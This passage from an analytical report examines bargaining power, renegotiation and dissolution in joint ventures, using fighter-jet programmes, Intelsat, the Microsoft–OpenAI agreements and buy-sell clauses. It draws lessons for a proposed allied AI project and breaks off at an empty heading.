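In the early 1980s, France, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain discussed a common European fighter. France wanted a lighter aircraft that could operate from a carrier, and wanted Dassault to lead. The others refused. In August 1985, Britain, West Germany and Italy decided to go ahead without France, and Spain soon joined them in what became the Eurofighter. Dassault flew a demonstrator of the Rafale less than a year later, so the threat to build alone was credible.

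The remaining four countries planned to buy 765 aircraft, and work was divided roughly in proportion to their orders. Britain and Germany were to take 250 aircraft each (about 33% of the work each), Italy 165 (21%) and Spain 100 (13%). In 1992, after the Cold War ended, the German defence minister, Volker Rühe, tried to leave the project and then settled for a somewhat cheaper version. Germany cut its planned order to 140.

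The other countries also reduced their orders, though by much less. Under the original rule, Germany was entitled to about 24% of the work, but it did not want to give up so much. The partners compromised in the mid-1990s. Germany would buy 40 more aircraft, bringing its order to 180 out of 620 and its share of the work to about 29%. Britain's share rose to 37%, while Italy had about 20% and Spain 14%.

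This looks like a mild form of hold-up. Germany had some leverage because the partners had been spending on full development since 1988, and its departure would have left three countries to pay for an aircraft designed for four. But the workshare rule limited what Germany could demand, because it had to buy more aircraft to keep more work.

### Two weaker partners lose ground

Turkey joined the F-35 programme in 2002 with a contribution of about $175 million and planned to buy 100 aircraft. Its companies made more than 900 different parts. In July 2019, after Turkey began receiving Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, the United States removed it from the programme. American officials feared that Russia could use the missile system to learn how to detect the F-35.

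Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, estimated that moving Turkey's F-35 work to other suppliers would cost $500–600 million. That was less than 0.2% of the more than $400 billion the United States expected to spend on acquiring its F-35s. Lord expected Turkey to lose more than $9 billion of future work. Replacing the Turkish suppliers took time, though, and some were still delivering parts in 2022.

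Belfield's proposal for an allied AI project resembles the F-35 programme, so Turkey's experience is relevant to it, though this is an inference. A junior partner that supplies something replaceable gives the leader a reason to delay a break with it but may not be able to prevent one. The Dutch company ASML would be much harder to replace than a maker of aircraft parts, so the Netherlands would be safer than Turkey was.

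Indonesia's part in South Korea's KF-21 fighter shrank for a different reason. Indonesia agreed to pay 20% of the 8.1 trillion won development cost, or about 1.6 trillion won, and expected to receive technology and build 48 aircraft at home. The South Korean government was to pay 60%, and the manufacturer, Korea Aerospace Industries, the remaining 20%. Indonesia soon fell behind on its payments, and in 2022 it ordered 42 Rafales from France.

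In 2024, South Korea accepted Indonesia's proposal to cut the Indonesian contribution to 600 billion won, about 7% of the programme's original total cost, and the two countries revised their agreement in 2025. Indonesia would also receive less technology. South Korea had already flown several prototypes and needed the aircraft for its own air force, so it paid the difference. Indonesia had in effect kept a small stake while it looked for aircraft elsewhere, as a company might treat a joint venture as a real option.

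### Can three equal partners hold GCAP together?

Britain, Italy and Japan launched the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in December 2022 by combining a British-Italian project with a Japanese one. A treaty governs the programme. BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese company each own a third of Edgewing, the joint venture that designs the aircraft. In April 2026 the three governments gave Edgewing its first contract, worth £686 million. It received a £4.6 billion contract for the next stage of design in July.

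The partners tried to settle their disputes early. Air Data News' *How could Germany fit into the GCAP next generation fighter program* reports that work is meant to be divided according to each country's financial and technical contribution, while the partnership stays equal. Those aims could conflict if one country falls behind. An analyst quoted by Tran considers Britain the weakest partner, mainly for financial reasons, and thinks Japan is effectively leading development. Britain's defence secretary, John Healey, resigned in June over the government's failure to fund defence adequately.

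Germany could help fund the programme, but Airbus wants "a significant portion of the work and the leadership". If Germany became a fourth equal partner, each founder's share would fall from 33% to 25%. The founders would keep the same amount of work only if German orders and funding made the programme a third larger. They would also have to reopen agreements that took years to reach, and Japan is particularly anxious to avoid delays.

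Before Japan joined, Sweden left the British-led project because it needed a new aircraft at a different time, according to SLDinfo's *Beyond FCAS* (2026). GCAP's three present partners have stayed together for four years, which is encouraging. However, FCAS was still signing new contracts after five years, and GCAP has not yet reached the production-order stage.

### Did the partner with the best alternative leave?

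These cases cannot show how often partners leave, because they were chosen for being dramatic or interesting. Britain, West Germany and Italy built the Tornado together without a comparable split, and programmes that run smoothly attract less attention. The cases can still show whether partners behave roughly as the theories predict.

| Programme | Who left or reduced its part | Could it build a fighter alone at the time? | What happened to the programme |
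|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter, 1985 | France, before the final shares were agreed | Yes | Four other countries built it |
| F-35, 2019 | Turkey, which the United States removed | No | It continued with new suppliers |
| KF-21, 2024–25 | Indonesia, from 20% to about 7% of development costs | No | South Korea paid more |
| FCAS fighter, 2026 | Germany withdrew after a deadlock with Dassault | No; France had the skills but not the money | The joint fighter ended |
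| GCAP, since 2022 | None of the three founders | Probably none could afford to | Design continues |

France's departure in 1985 fits the theory best, because France was the partner that could most easily build alone. Turkey and Indonesia do not fit it, because neither could build a comparable aircraft alone, and the strongest partner ended the relationship with Turkey. A theory about departures might miss cases in which a strong partner removes a weak one instead of leaving.

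FCAS is harder to classify because the partners had different kinds of strength. France's outside option came from Dassault's skills, and Germany's came from its money. IRIS expects Germany's defence budget to be twice the size of France's in 2029. Germany was spending much less when the programme began, and both countries had more reason to compromise.

The example of A and B shows how this might end a project. At first the project is worth 100, and each could get 20 alone. Suppose their different needs then reduce the value of a common aircraft to 70, while the value of working separately rises to 30 each. The gain from staying together falls from 60 to 10. If each is too optimistic and thinks it could get 40 alone, they will separate even though they would have done better together.

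There were signs of such optimism in FCAS. RUSI warned before the break that neither France nor Germany seemed able to develop the aircraft with its existing national resources. Five months after the break, Germany had no agreed partner. Joining GCAP may have looked like a good alternative while FCAS was still running, but Germany would need the consent of three governments that have their own workshare to protect. A country's outside option can therefore become less valuable once potential partners know that the country needs them.

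### Did money already spent hold the partners together?

Money that a partner cannot recover should not, by itself, affect whether it stays. But earlier spending can make the joint aircraft much cheaper to finish than a new one would be to develop. Suppose developing a fighter costs 10. If the partners have spent 6, they need only 4 more to finish, while a country that starts again must find up to 10. If they have spent only 0.3, a country that leaves loses very little progress.

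FCAS was close to the second situation. The companies had done years of design work but had not begun the expensive work of building a prototype. France also left the Eurofighter programme before the main spending. By contrast, Germany stayed in the Eurofighter programme in the 1990s despite trying to leave, and South Korea continued with the KF-21 when Indonesia stopped paying in full. The pattern is consistent with the theory, though Germany and South Korea also wanted the aircraft.

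The prospect of losing work and aircraft did not persuade Turkey to give up the Russian missiles. Its government evidently had other priorities, as did the revolutionary governments Kennedy describes when they nationalised foreign companies.

FCAS also lost the stability it had gained from its link to a joint tank project. The two governments had begun both projects at about the same time, and German politicians had accepted compromises on the fighter partly to keep the tank project going. RUSI explains that keeping it going mattered less once Germany's tank industry was seeing its strongest growth in decades. The steadying effect that Kogut found in other business agreements may therefore fade when one partner no longer needs those agreements. The tank project has also been scaled back. By July 2026, the two countries had agreed to develop eight areas of technology for their own vehicles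 instead of a single vehicle, according to OSW's *Franco-German deterrence exercises and defence cooperation planning* (2026).

### Does a clear leader help?

A dominant leader helped the F-35 and the KF-21 survive the loss of a partner or its money. The United States and South Korea controlled the designs and could continue without asking their partners. Dassault has also led a successful joint project, the experimental Neuron drone, in which companies from other European countries did about half the work by value.

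FCAS had a leader in name, but its partners never agreed on what the leader could decide. Dassault thought that leading work on the fighter meant choosing suppliers and settling the design, while Airbus thought an equal partnership limited those powers. A leader with unclear powers may be worse than no leader, because both sides can claim that the original agreement supports them.

The Eurofighter programme produced hundreds of aircraft without a dominant country, so partners can manage without one. GCAP's three partners are trying something similar through a joint company that they own equally. IRIS thinks that a joint company might have helped FCAS by giving Airbus and Dassault a common interest, but that Dassault would have refused to create one. A good structure may therefore be partly a sign that the partners were already willing to cooperate.

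Having a leader also helps a programme survive more than it helps the weaker members. Turkey lost its aircraft and its work, while the F-35 programme continued. By inference, a government choosing between an equal partnership and a junior role in a shared AI project would face the same trade-off.

### Needs and politics

Bargaining power alone does not explain why France twice left a European fighter programme or let one collapse. Both times, the points in dispute included whether the aircraft could operate from a carrier. The French navy needs one that can, and no division of the work would have changed that. Similarly, Sweden left the British project over timing, and Turkey was removed after a security dispute. If partners want different things, offering them a larger share of the work may only postpone the break.

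Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it’s dead* (2026) points out that building two separate aircraft would lose much of the saving that had justified cooperation. But that saving goes mainly to taxpayers. Dassault may earn more from all of a French fighter than from a third of a European one, even if the French government pays more. Airbus's factories and workers similarly stood to gain from a German-led aircraft.

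These interests had strong political support. Most of Germany's combat aircraft industry is in Bavaria, and the Bavarian party in Merz's coalition had grown more influential. The decline of the car industry also made aviation jobs more important, and the IG Metall union welcomed the end of the joint fighter. In France, Macron was politically weak and had little influence over the family-controlled Dassault. A member of the National Assembly pressed the government to guarantee that Dassault would remain the fighter's "natural leader".

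The two governments blamed the companies for the failure, but IRIS replies that the governments had known about the industrial conflict from the start and had not dealt with it. Chatham House concludes that governments have few tools for making a defence company cooperate when it prefers to work alone. A company with an outside option can therefore end a project between governments even when its own government would be better off staying in.

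## How did Intelsat and the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership change as partners grew stronger?

When partners' relative strength changes, they can also rewrite their deal and keep working together. The members of Intelsat, the satellite organisation, promised at the start to renegotiate and then did so. Microsoft and OpenAI announced no schedule for renegotiating, but they have revised their agreement at least three times since the beginning of 2025.

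### Why the United States shared its satellites

The United States could have built a satellite network alone. It had a substantial technical lead in the early 1960s, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with some government-appointed directors, to set up a global system with other countries. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors, and it ordered the first satellite before any other country had signed an agreement. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that their technology was not good enough.

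The American government wanted partners mainly for political reasons. It hoped to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union by bringing satellite links to developing countries, and imposing the system on them would have looked worse. It also needed ground stations abroad, as well as radio frequencies from an international body in which each country had one vote. It was in a hurry, partly because the telephone company AT&T was planning a system that would have served mostly rich countries.

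In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. Members contributed capital and paid to use the satellites. They received a return on their capital and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Their companies could expect contracts in proportion to each country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. This condition avoided some of the workshare problems of the fighter programmes.

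Votes depended on expected use, which the members estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. New members would reduce the existing members' shares, but they could not hold more than 17% in total, and the United States was guaranteed at least 50.5%.

The American majority was not enough for fourteen kinds of important decision, which needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. The Europeans held about 31%, and Canada, Japan and Australia together held only 8.5%, so a united Europe could at first block these decisions. But for some of them, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, and Canada, Japan and Australia could then supply the votes. The United States had insisted on including these three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. In practice, members made most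 decisions unanimously.

### Growing strength or an old promise?

The interim agreements required the United States to call negotiations on permanent ones. All sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept weak terms in 1964 and expect to bargain from a stronger position later. The United States could accept renegotiation because it cared most about the early choices, especially the type of satellite. It got the geostationary satellites it wanted, which stay above the same point on the Earth and need simpler ground stations than AT&T's planned system. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

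Negotiations on the definitive agreements began in February 1969, and the agreements took effect four years later.

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American vote | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | No more than 40%, however much it used the system |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Regional satellite systems | Not allowed | Possible through an agreed procedure |
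| Main decision-making bodies | One committee, with votes based on use | An assembly with one vote per country, a meeting with votes based on use, and a board for daily management |

The promise explains the timing of the talks, and it set some requirements for the permanent agreements. They had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and let all parties contribute to policy. But the promise did not set the American vote at 40% or take management away from COMSAT, so the members had to bargain over those terms.

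The change on regional systems is better evidence that the other members had become stronger, because it went against the original commitment. The 1964 agreements committed everyone to a single global system, and the United States wanted to keep the ban on separate ones. The members kept the wording about a single system but created a procedure for setting up others. Countries had little reason to press for this unless they expected to be able to build or buy their own satellites.

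Intelsat's growing membership probably mattered as well as technology. Amending the unresolved parts of the text at the final conference required a two-thirds majority, and countries without a satellite industry could help form it.

The members made the promise because they expected their relative strength to change, so the promise and their strength are not entirely separate causes. The promise seems to explain the timing and the orderly procedure, while the other members' numbers and growing capability seem to explain more of the terms. Like the rising payments in Thomas and Worrall's model, a partner's larger share in 1973 is therefore weak evidence that anybody had broken the original deal.

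The arrangement gave the United States a reason to delay, because the old voting rules stayed in force until new agreements replaced them. American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible, and it lasted eight and a half years. A stricter design could have ended the American majority on a fixed date, whether or not the members had agreed on a replacement.

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade. It faced competition from national systems in the 1970s, regional ones such as Eutelsat and Arabsat in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. This competition was more damaging because Intelsat's rules required it to charge every country the same price. For example, if cables forced it to cut the price of a transatlantic connection from 10 to 6, it also had to charge 6 in a country without cables, where customers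 might have paid 12.

Intelsat became a private company in 2001 because developed countries no longer supported the organisation and the end of the Cold War had removed much of the American political motive for it. By then it had achieved its founders' aims. Members' alternatives to Intelsat had first led to new terms and later made joint ownership unnecessary.

### OpenAI outgrows a single supplier

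When the partnership began, Microsoft was a rich company and OpenAI was a research organisation that needed money and compute. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider by 2023. Its total funding commitment later reached $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.7 billion by the end of 2025 (Game Industry Library, 2026). In return, Microsoft gained rights to OpenAI's technology and a share of its revenue.

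This money did not give Microsoft control. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 without warning Microsoft, whose chief executive was reportedly furious. Altman soon returned, and Microsoft received a non-voting board seat, according to Windows Central.

The companies ended the cloud exclusivity in January 2025, presumably because OpenAI wanted more compute than one supplier could quickly provide. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it new computing business before going elsewhere. Microsoft also remained the only cloud provider for OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

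### What moved in October 2025

By the autumn of 2025, each company wanted something that the other could block. OpenAI wanted Microsoft's support for turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft wanted its rights to last longer and wanted the freedom to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself.

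Several of Microsoft's rights were due to end when AGI arrived. There is no agreed test for AGI, so OpenAI could have declared it and deprived Microsoft of those rights. Even an unspoken threat to do so would have strengthened OpenAI's position in any negotiation. Under the new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration.

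Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, subject to safety measures. Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models, would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Research was defined to exclude model architecture, weights and the code for running and adjusting models, so Microsoft kept its rights to those for longer.

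Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute limits well above what companies then used to train leading models. Such limits are one way to slow a learning race, because a partner can use what it has learned but cannot immediately build a superior rival.

OpenAI gained more freedom to work with others. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. OpenAI could develop products with other companies, but any resulting API products had to stay on Azure. It could also release some models with open weights and serve American national security customers through any cloud. Microsoft's rights excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware.

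Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the new corporation. Its stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, but it was still worth roughly $135 billion, more than ten times Microsoft's total funding commitment.

### How Amazon reopened the deal

This settlement lasted six months. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of cloud services from Amazon, and in February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. According to index.vn, the conditions gave Amazon exclusive rights to host some of OpenAI's new technology, but Microsoft denied the same day that the rights would be exclusive. The Financial Times reported in March that Microsoft was considering legal action.

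OpenAI also had commercial reasons to want new terms. According to index.vn, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an April memo that the partnership limited OpenAI's reach among business customers. Many companies already keep their data and software with Amazon or Google, and some may have been reluctant to use Azure just to get OpenAI's models. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had contracts with both Amazon and Google.

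Microsoft had alternatives too. Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, had become an Azure customer, and Microsoft was developing its own models, called MAI. It told investors that MAI models were generating images in Bing and PowerPoint, and that it was preparing another to transcribe speech in Copilot and Teams. It was also building on OpenAI's technology to cut the cost of running its own products.

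OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced the next revision on 27 April. The table shows the main terms that moved.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | OpenAI may buy anywhere, and commits to another $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API on Azure only until AGI, apart from US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Everything on any cloud, but products launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them |
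| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that comes first | No change announced |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI, but paid over a longer period | Through 2030 at the same percentage, whatever happens to the technology, up to a total cap |
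| Microsoft's revenue share payments to OpenAI | Continue | End |

The percentage is 20%, according to index.vn, but the companies did not announce the size of the cap. An invented example shows why both might have preferred the new terms. Suppose that under the old terms OpenAI would owe Microsoft 10 a year for five years, but the payments would stop if the panel verified AGI. If Microsoft saw a one-in-five chance of that happening each year before the payment was due, it would expect about 27 in total. It would then prefer a guaranteed 30 under the new terms, even though that is much less than the full 50. If OpenAI thought the panel was unlikely to verify AGI before 2030, it would expect to pay nearly 50 under the old terms and would also prefer to pay 30.

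Removing AGI from the revenue share took away most of the clause's remaining power. The clause may still determine when Microsoft loses its research rights, since the companies announced no change to that part. Neither company appears to have announced another revision since April.

### Looser terms, larger payments

Both OpenAI and Microsoft gained from the changes to their partnership. OpenAI won the freedom to buy and sell on any cloud, and Microsoft won longer rights to the models, permission to build AGI and an end to its own revenue share payments. In terms of the earlier example, A and B have both improved their outside options, so each has less reason to accept restrictions. When both partners can get more elsewhere, the terms may loosen without moving far towards either side.

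Microsoft has used its freedom to reduce its dependence on OpenAI. In June 2026 it presented its own frontier models, according to Sweezy's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026). Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) describes Microsoft's broader shift to a mix of its own and other companies' models, and reports a $3.2 billion quarterly gain on its stake in Anthropic. Learning from OpenAI during years of access to its technology may have helped Microsoft, but Microsoft's money, its own researchers and its other suppliers could also explain much of the progress.

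The two companies nevertheless do more business together than before. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, reports that Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share, was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of that year, equal to about three months of business at the average rate. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it earned from Xbox.

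Microsoft's AI business depends on OpenAI much more than these totals suggest. *“Around 70%” of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an estimate that OpenAI accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. According to TechCrunch's *Microsoft gained $7.6 billion from OpenAI last quarter*, OpenAI also accounted for 45% of the $625 billion in signed contracts that Microsoft had yet to fulfil at the end of 2025. That is about $281 billion, most of which must come from the October promise to buy Azure services.

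This puts Microsoft partly in the position of an investor that has already built its facilities. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to regulators, values its servers, network equipment and software at $216 billion before depreciation, up from $133 billion a year earlier. Microsoft had also signed $329 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mainly for data centres. If OpenAI demanded lower prices, Microsoft would have to consider how quickly it could find other customers for those data centres. Demand for compute is high, and other customers could probably use much of the equipment, but replacing so large a customer could still be difficult.

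Microsoft's stake of about 27% gives it a reason to avoid harming OpenAI, since it would bear that share of OpenAI's losses. Volkswagen has a much weaker incentive to protect XPeng, of which it owns 4.99%, though newer investors may since have reduced Microsoft's percentage. Microsoft's stake doesn't constrain OpenAI, which would lose more by giving up Azure's capacity than by upsetting a shareholder.

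### When does a planned renegotiation help?

Intelsat's members replaced their original terms once, after eight and a half years. Microsoft and OpenAI revised theirs three times in fifteen months, usually because one of them wanted to do something the existing terms restricted. Intelsat's schedule did not make the bargaining quick, but because of it the members knew in advance that the first terms were temporary. Intelsat would count as unstable in 1973 if every loss of majority control were treated as instability, but not under Inkpen and Beamish's definition, because the members had planned the change.

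A promise to renegotiate is useful when a weak partner expects to become stronger. Suppose a project is worth 100 a year, and that the leader could get 40 alone and its partner 10. If they split the gain from cooperating equally, the leader receives 65 and the partner 35. If the partner could later get 40 alone, each would receive 50 after renegotiating. The leader gives up 15 by keeping its promise, but the partner could probably have forced it to reopen the terms anyway, so the promise is fairly easy to believe.

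If the leader's outside option rises to 80 while its partner's stays at 10, the same calculation gives the leader 85 and the partner 15. A duty to renegotiate would then reopen the deal just when the partner was weakest. Intelsat's members all expected the American lead to shrink, but members of a shared AI project could not be sure that it would. Forethought acknowledges that if American dominance in AI grew, the United States might be less willing to trade later influence for early control.

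This suggests that a weaker member of such a project would want more than a date for new talks. It could ask for a minimum share or vote that the talks could not reduce, as the United States did in 1964 with its 50.5%. The commitment problem would remain, because a much stronger leader might ignore the minimum.

The ability to sue each other gives companies some help with this problem. Suppose Microsoft had an even chance of winning a claim worth 20 against OpenAI, and that a trial would cost each company 2. Microsoft would expect to gain 8 and OpenAI to lose 12, so both would prefer a settlement in which OpenAI paid Microsoft an amount between 8 and 12. The two companies reached their April agreement about a month after the report that Microsoft was considering legal action. A credible claim would have given Microsoft something to trade, though the timing does not prove that the threat produced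 the agreement.

States can rarely rely on a court in this way, so a weaker government in the same dispute would have to bargain with what it could withhold, such as chips, electricity or its vote. Intelsat's smaller members could withhold ground stations and votes, and the United States needed their goodwill for its contest with the Soviet Union.

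## Who keeps what when a joint project breaks up?

Intelsat's members and the two AI companies agreed on new terms and carried on. Partners that cannot agree have to divide what they own together. They could sell everything to an outsider and split the money, but specialised equipment is often worth much less to outsiders, and a government may forbid the sale. Usually one partner buys the other's share, so they need to settle who buys and at what price.

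### Why partners misstate what the assets are worth

Suppose A and B each own half of a venture that would be worth 120 to A as sole owner and 80 to B. B's half is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both would gain from a sale at any price between those figures. But each knows only its own figure. B has reason to claim that it won't sell for less than 55, and A has reason to claim that it won't pay more than 45. If both stick to these claims, the sale fails even though both would have gained from it.

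*Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) shows when a procedure exists that always gives the asset to the partner who values it most and that no partner would refuse to join. The model assumes that each partner's valuation is private and independent of the others', that all the valuations come from the same range, and that everyone has enough cash. Under these assumptions, such a procedure always exists if the shares are equal and never exists if one partner owns everything. With two partners whose valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, it exists as long as neither owns more than about 79%.

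Equal shares help because neither partner knows whether it will end up buying or selling, and each has as much at stake either way. A partner that exaggerates the value may have to buy at an inflated price, and one that understates it may have to sell too cheaply. A partner with 95% would either buy 5% of the venture or sell 95%, so it could gain much more from a high price than it could lose, which gives it a clear reason to exaggerate.

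Having more partners also helps. Under the same assumptions, 58% of all possible ownership splits pass the test with two partners, 93% with four and 99% with six. By the same formula, Forethought's plan to give the United States 52% of an "Intelsat for AGI" would pass if the other eight founders divided the rest equally. But the formula assumes that any founder might value the project most and could pay for it, which is doubtful when one of them is the United States.

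The procedure is complicated, and most partners use something simpler. Large shareholders receive a payment in advance, then everyone bids, and even losing bidders may have to pay. Someone has to know the range of likely valuations to calculate the advance payments.

### One partner names the price and the other chooses

Under a *buy-sell clause*, also called a Texas shootout, one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. The table shows what happens in the example if A names a price for half of the venture.

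| Price A names | What B does | A ends up with | B ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Buys A's half | 30 | 50 |
| 45 | Sells its half | 75 | 45 |
| 60 | Sells its half | 60 | 60 |
| 70 | Sells its half | 50 | 70 |

If A named a very low price, B would buy. A does best to name a price just above 40 if it knows B's valuation, and the venture then goes to the partner who values it more.

If A knows only that the venture's value to B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, A does best to name a price of 55 for a half share. A values half the venture at 60, but it names slightly less because it expects to buy more often than to sell. If B values the venture at 115, B will buy at 55, and A will lose a venture that it values more than B does.

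A lack of cash can do more damage. Suppose the venture is worth 80 to A and 120 to B, but B can raise only 20. A names a price of 25. B wants to buy at that price but cannot, so it has to sell its half, which is worth 60 to it, for 25. Brooks, Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?*, warn of such predatory offers and suggest giving the poorer partner time to find the money, or letting it pay out of later profits.

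Pommey (2020), in *Partnership Dissolution with Cash-Constrained Agents*, shows that partners can need a lot of cash to dissolve a partnership, even with a well-designed procedure. If four equal partners own an asset worth up to 1 million, each may need 0.8 million. When some partners have less cash than others, equal shares are no longer best, and those partners should start with larger ones. In most joint projects, the partner with the most money gets the largest share instead.

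A partner that knows less about the venture's value is also at a disadvantage if it has to name the price at which the other may buy or sell. Suppose a venture is worth either 250 or 500 to whichever partner ends up owning it, and only B knows which. If A names 125 for half and the venture is worth 500, B buys A's half and nets 375. If A names 250 and the venture is worth 250, B sells, and A pays the full value of the venture for B's half.

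Brooks and colleagues used these values in an experiment with 116 students, who could make a buy-sell offer or simply offer to buy or to sell. When both partners knew the value, fewer than a tenth of offers were buy-sell. A buy-sell price tends to divide the gain equally, while someone who makes a simple offer can try to take most of it. But the other partner sometimes refuses. About 15% of pairs failed to agree when both knew the value, and 51% failed when the value was high and the partner making the offer did not know it.

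Companies also seem to avoid using the clause. In a survey of American property investment trusts, all 33 respondents included one in their agreements, but 82% said it was rarely or never used. The brewers Carlsberg and Scottish & Newcastle had one in their Russian joint venture, but Carlsberg joined Heineken in a bid for all of Scottish & Newcastle instead of using it. A manager on the other side accused Carlsberg of trying to get the venture cheaply.

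Experiments disagree about how well the buy-sell clause works when people do use it. *Partnership dissolution mechanisms in the laboratory* (Kittsteiner, Ockenfels and Trhal, 2012) found that it did slightly better than an auction, because many people named their true valuation even when, in theory, they would have done better not to. In *Dissolving an ambiguous partnership* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2023), 220 people divided an asset that would pay €20 or nothing, with unknown odds. An auction did better than the buy-sell clause, but each gave the asset to the partner who valued it more in at most two thirds of cases. Free bargaining did worse, and 32% of pairs reached no agreement. An unfinished AI model is much more like this asset than like one with known odds, so partners would be unwise to leave everything to negotiation when the project breaks up.

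In a shared AI project, the member that runs the training would probably know most about what the model can do. Moldovanu, in *How to Dissolve a Partnership*, identifies unequal information as a major obstacle when what one partner knows affects the asset's value to the others. Brooks and colleagues show that a partner that is both better informed and better able to run the business gains from starting a buy-sell procedure. A weaker member therefore has reason to be wary of a buy-sell clause, even if it looks even-handed.

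### What a departing partner may use

Besides a price for the business, the partners need to settle who may use the ideas behind it. Contracts usually separate *background* intellectual property, which a partner brought into the project, from *foreground* intellectual property, which the project created. Each partner normally keeps its background property and lets the project use it. The foreground property may belong to the venture or to whichever partner created it, with a licence for the others.

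The results of a joint project are hard to use separately from what its members already owned. If a project develops a new way of training models that runs only on one member's private software, another member who leaves with full rights to the method but none to the software gains very little. The dispute over the Franco-German fighter was also partly about access to existing designs.

Under the permanent agreements in INTELSAT (1971), contractors kept ownership of what they invented while working for Intelsat, but members could use those inventions free of charge in the satellite system and on fair terms for anything else. Intelsat also had to secure the right for members to use a contractor's older technology on fair terms, but only where they needed it to use the new inventions and only as far as the contractor was free to grant that right.

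Know-how is harder to divide because staff remember it. Partners therefore often agree to keep information confidential, not to hire one another's staff for a time, and not to compete with the venture after leaving. EU competition law limits such promises. According to Debevoise's *EU Commission Ends Antitrust Proceeding After Areva and Siemens Agree to Limit* (2012), a ban on competing must be directly related to the venture and reasonably necessary for it, though it can still bind a parent company that has left.

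### Siemens pays for leaving early

The German company Siemens and the French company Areva created a nuclear joint venture, Areva NP, in 2001. Siemens held 34% and had the right to sell its stake to Areva. It used this right in January 2009, saying that being a minority shareholder left it too little room for manoeuvre. According to AREVA (2011), Siemens representatives were talking openly within days about a new venture with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company.

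The partners had agreed in advance on how to set the price. An independent expert valued the stake at €1.62 billion in March 2011, and Areva paid in full. Arbitrators could then raise or lower the amount by up to 40%, so Siemens could have ended up with between €972 million and €2.27 billion. That May, they ordered Siemens to pay back €648 million, the full 40%, plus interest. The law firm Bär & Karrer (2013) reports that the arbitrators accepted Areva's claim that the talks with Rosatom had breached the ban on competing.

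The original ban was to last for up to 11 years after the venture ended, but the arbitrators cut it to four. In 2012 the European Commission got the companies to reduce it to three years for the venture's main products and to drop it for everything else. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Commission reasoned that Siemens had seen the venture's confidential information as a parent, but that after three years that information would be out of date or too uncertain to give it an unfair advantage.

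By then, Siemens no longer wanted to compete. DW's *Renouncing nuclear* (2011) reports that it left nuclear power in September 2011, six months after the Fukushima disaster, and cancelled its planned venture with Rosatom. It had paid €648 million over a partnership that never began. The penalty resembled a hostage whose value rose with the value of the stake. It compensated Areva but did not stop Siemens from looking for another partner.

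### Britain loses the secure part of Galileo

Galileo is the EU's satellite navigation system. Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion to it by the time it decided to leave the EU, and British companies had built important parts of the satellites. Galileo has an open signal that anyone can use and an encrypted one for governments and armed forces. In 2018 the EU insisted that Britain, as a future non-member, could no longer take part in secure work on the encrypted signal, under rules that Britain had helped to write.

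Britain might have negotiated the use of the encrypted signal, but the government did not want to rely on it without a role in developing it. Britain did not get its contribution back. The government set aside £92 million to plan its own system but dropped the idea in 2020, so Britain's outside option was weaker than the government had suggested during the dispute.

Britain can still use Galileo's open signal, like everyone else. The EU could withhold the encrypted signal because it controls the keys users need. If Galileo had been a file on a British computer, keeping Britain out would have been much harder.

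### Intelsat's price for a departing member

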